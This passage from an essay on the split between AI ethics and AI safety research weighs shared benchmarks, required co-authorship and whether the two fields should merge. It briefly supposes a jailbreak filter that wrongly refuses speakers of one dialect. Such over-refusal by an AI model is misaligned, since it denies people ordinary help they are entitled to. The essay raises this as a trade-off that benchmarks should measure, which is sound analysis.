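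Shared benchmarks have the clearest technical justification, because a safeguard against one kind of harm can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic text made models biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model passes only if it resists jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) and treats different groups fairly.

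Suppose a new filter cuts successful jailbreaks from 20% to 5% but raises wrongful refusals for speakers of one dialect from 2% to 12%. If its developers tested only for jailbreaks, the filter would look like a clear improvement. A benchmark that also measured wrongful refusals would force them to deal with the trade-off.

Few people are doing this kind of work. None of the 59 bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified was about robustness to attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Bridging papers were much more likely to deal with values. About 25% involved reward modelling, or training a system on what people prefer, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Organisers could therefore fill a joint session on whose values AI should follow fairly easily, but might have to commission papers for one on conflicting safeguards.

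Required co-authorship is the riskiest proposal. Roytburg and Miller suggest tracks, workshops and doctoral programmes in which technical and social scientists must write together. Co-authorships between the communities would then increase because of the requirement, so the increase would no longer be good evidence that the divide was closing. Some authors would probably add a colleague in name only, and philosophers and lawyers who write alone would have to find a partner or stay away. The idea seems most promising for doctoral students, who have had less time to settle into one community.

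Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want debates to use a shared vocabulary that separates disputes about facts from conflicts over values. Hoes and Gilardi used a survey to test whether warnings about extinction make people care less about bias, which is a factual question. How much future people should count against those alive now is a question of values that a survey can't settle. A good moderator could ask for evidence on the factual question and get each side to state its position accurately on the question of values.

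### The case against merging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on particular problems but doubt that merging the communities would be feasible or even desirable. Kasirzadeh co-edited IASEAI's proceedings, so this doubt comes partly from someone with a stake in the association's success.

Some argue that separate communities can follow independent lines of research, while a forced synthesis might weaken both. If two groups each have a 30% chance of overlooking some danger, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both overlook it is 9%. If they merge and adopt the same assumptions, the chance of missing it could rise to 30%. But a merged group that pooled its knowledge might do better than either group alone. The argument is also weaker where the two communities study different dangers, because then neither checks the other's work.

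Separation also has practical advantages. Researchers can do technical work without first settling a moral argument, and they may be able to keep their funding out of a political fight. The risk to funding became more relevant in September 2026, when the Trump administration attacked effective altruism. A fairness lab that depends on public money might reasonably prefer not to share a name and budget with a movement the government had just denounced.

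When the ethics and safety communities stay apart, each may rediscover what the other already knows, and problems that fall between them may get no attention. How much this matters depends on the problem. Someone auditing a welfare agency's software loses little by never meeting a safety researcher, because the audit doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. But people who build a jailbreak filter do need to know whom it wrongly blocks.

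The danger of a forced synthesis also depends on what a forum produces. A conference can publish two papers that contradict each other, but an organisation that speaks to governments needs a common position. At the Partnership on AI and the EU's expert group, that need weakened or removed some of the strongest demands. IASEAI does both kinds of work. Its conference doesn't require compromise, but its Council will face the same pressure when it develops policy. The call to action that ended the 2025 conference recommended global cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research, which people in both communities could support. They would find it much harder to agree on a ban on facial recognition or superintelligence.
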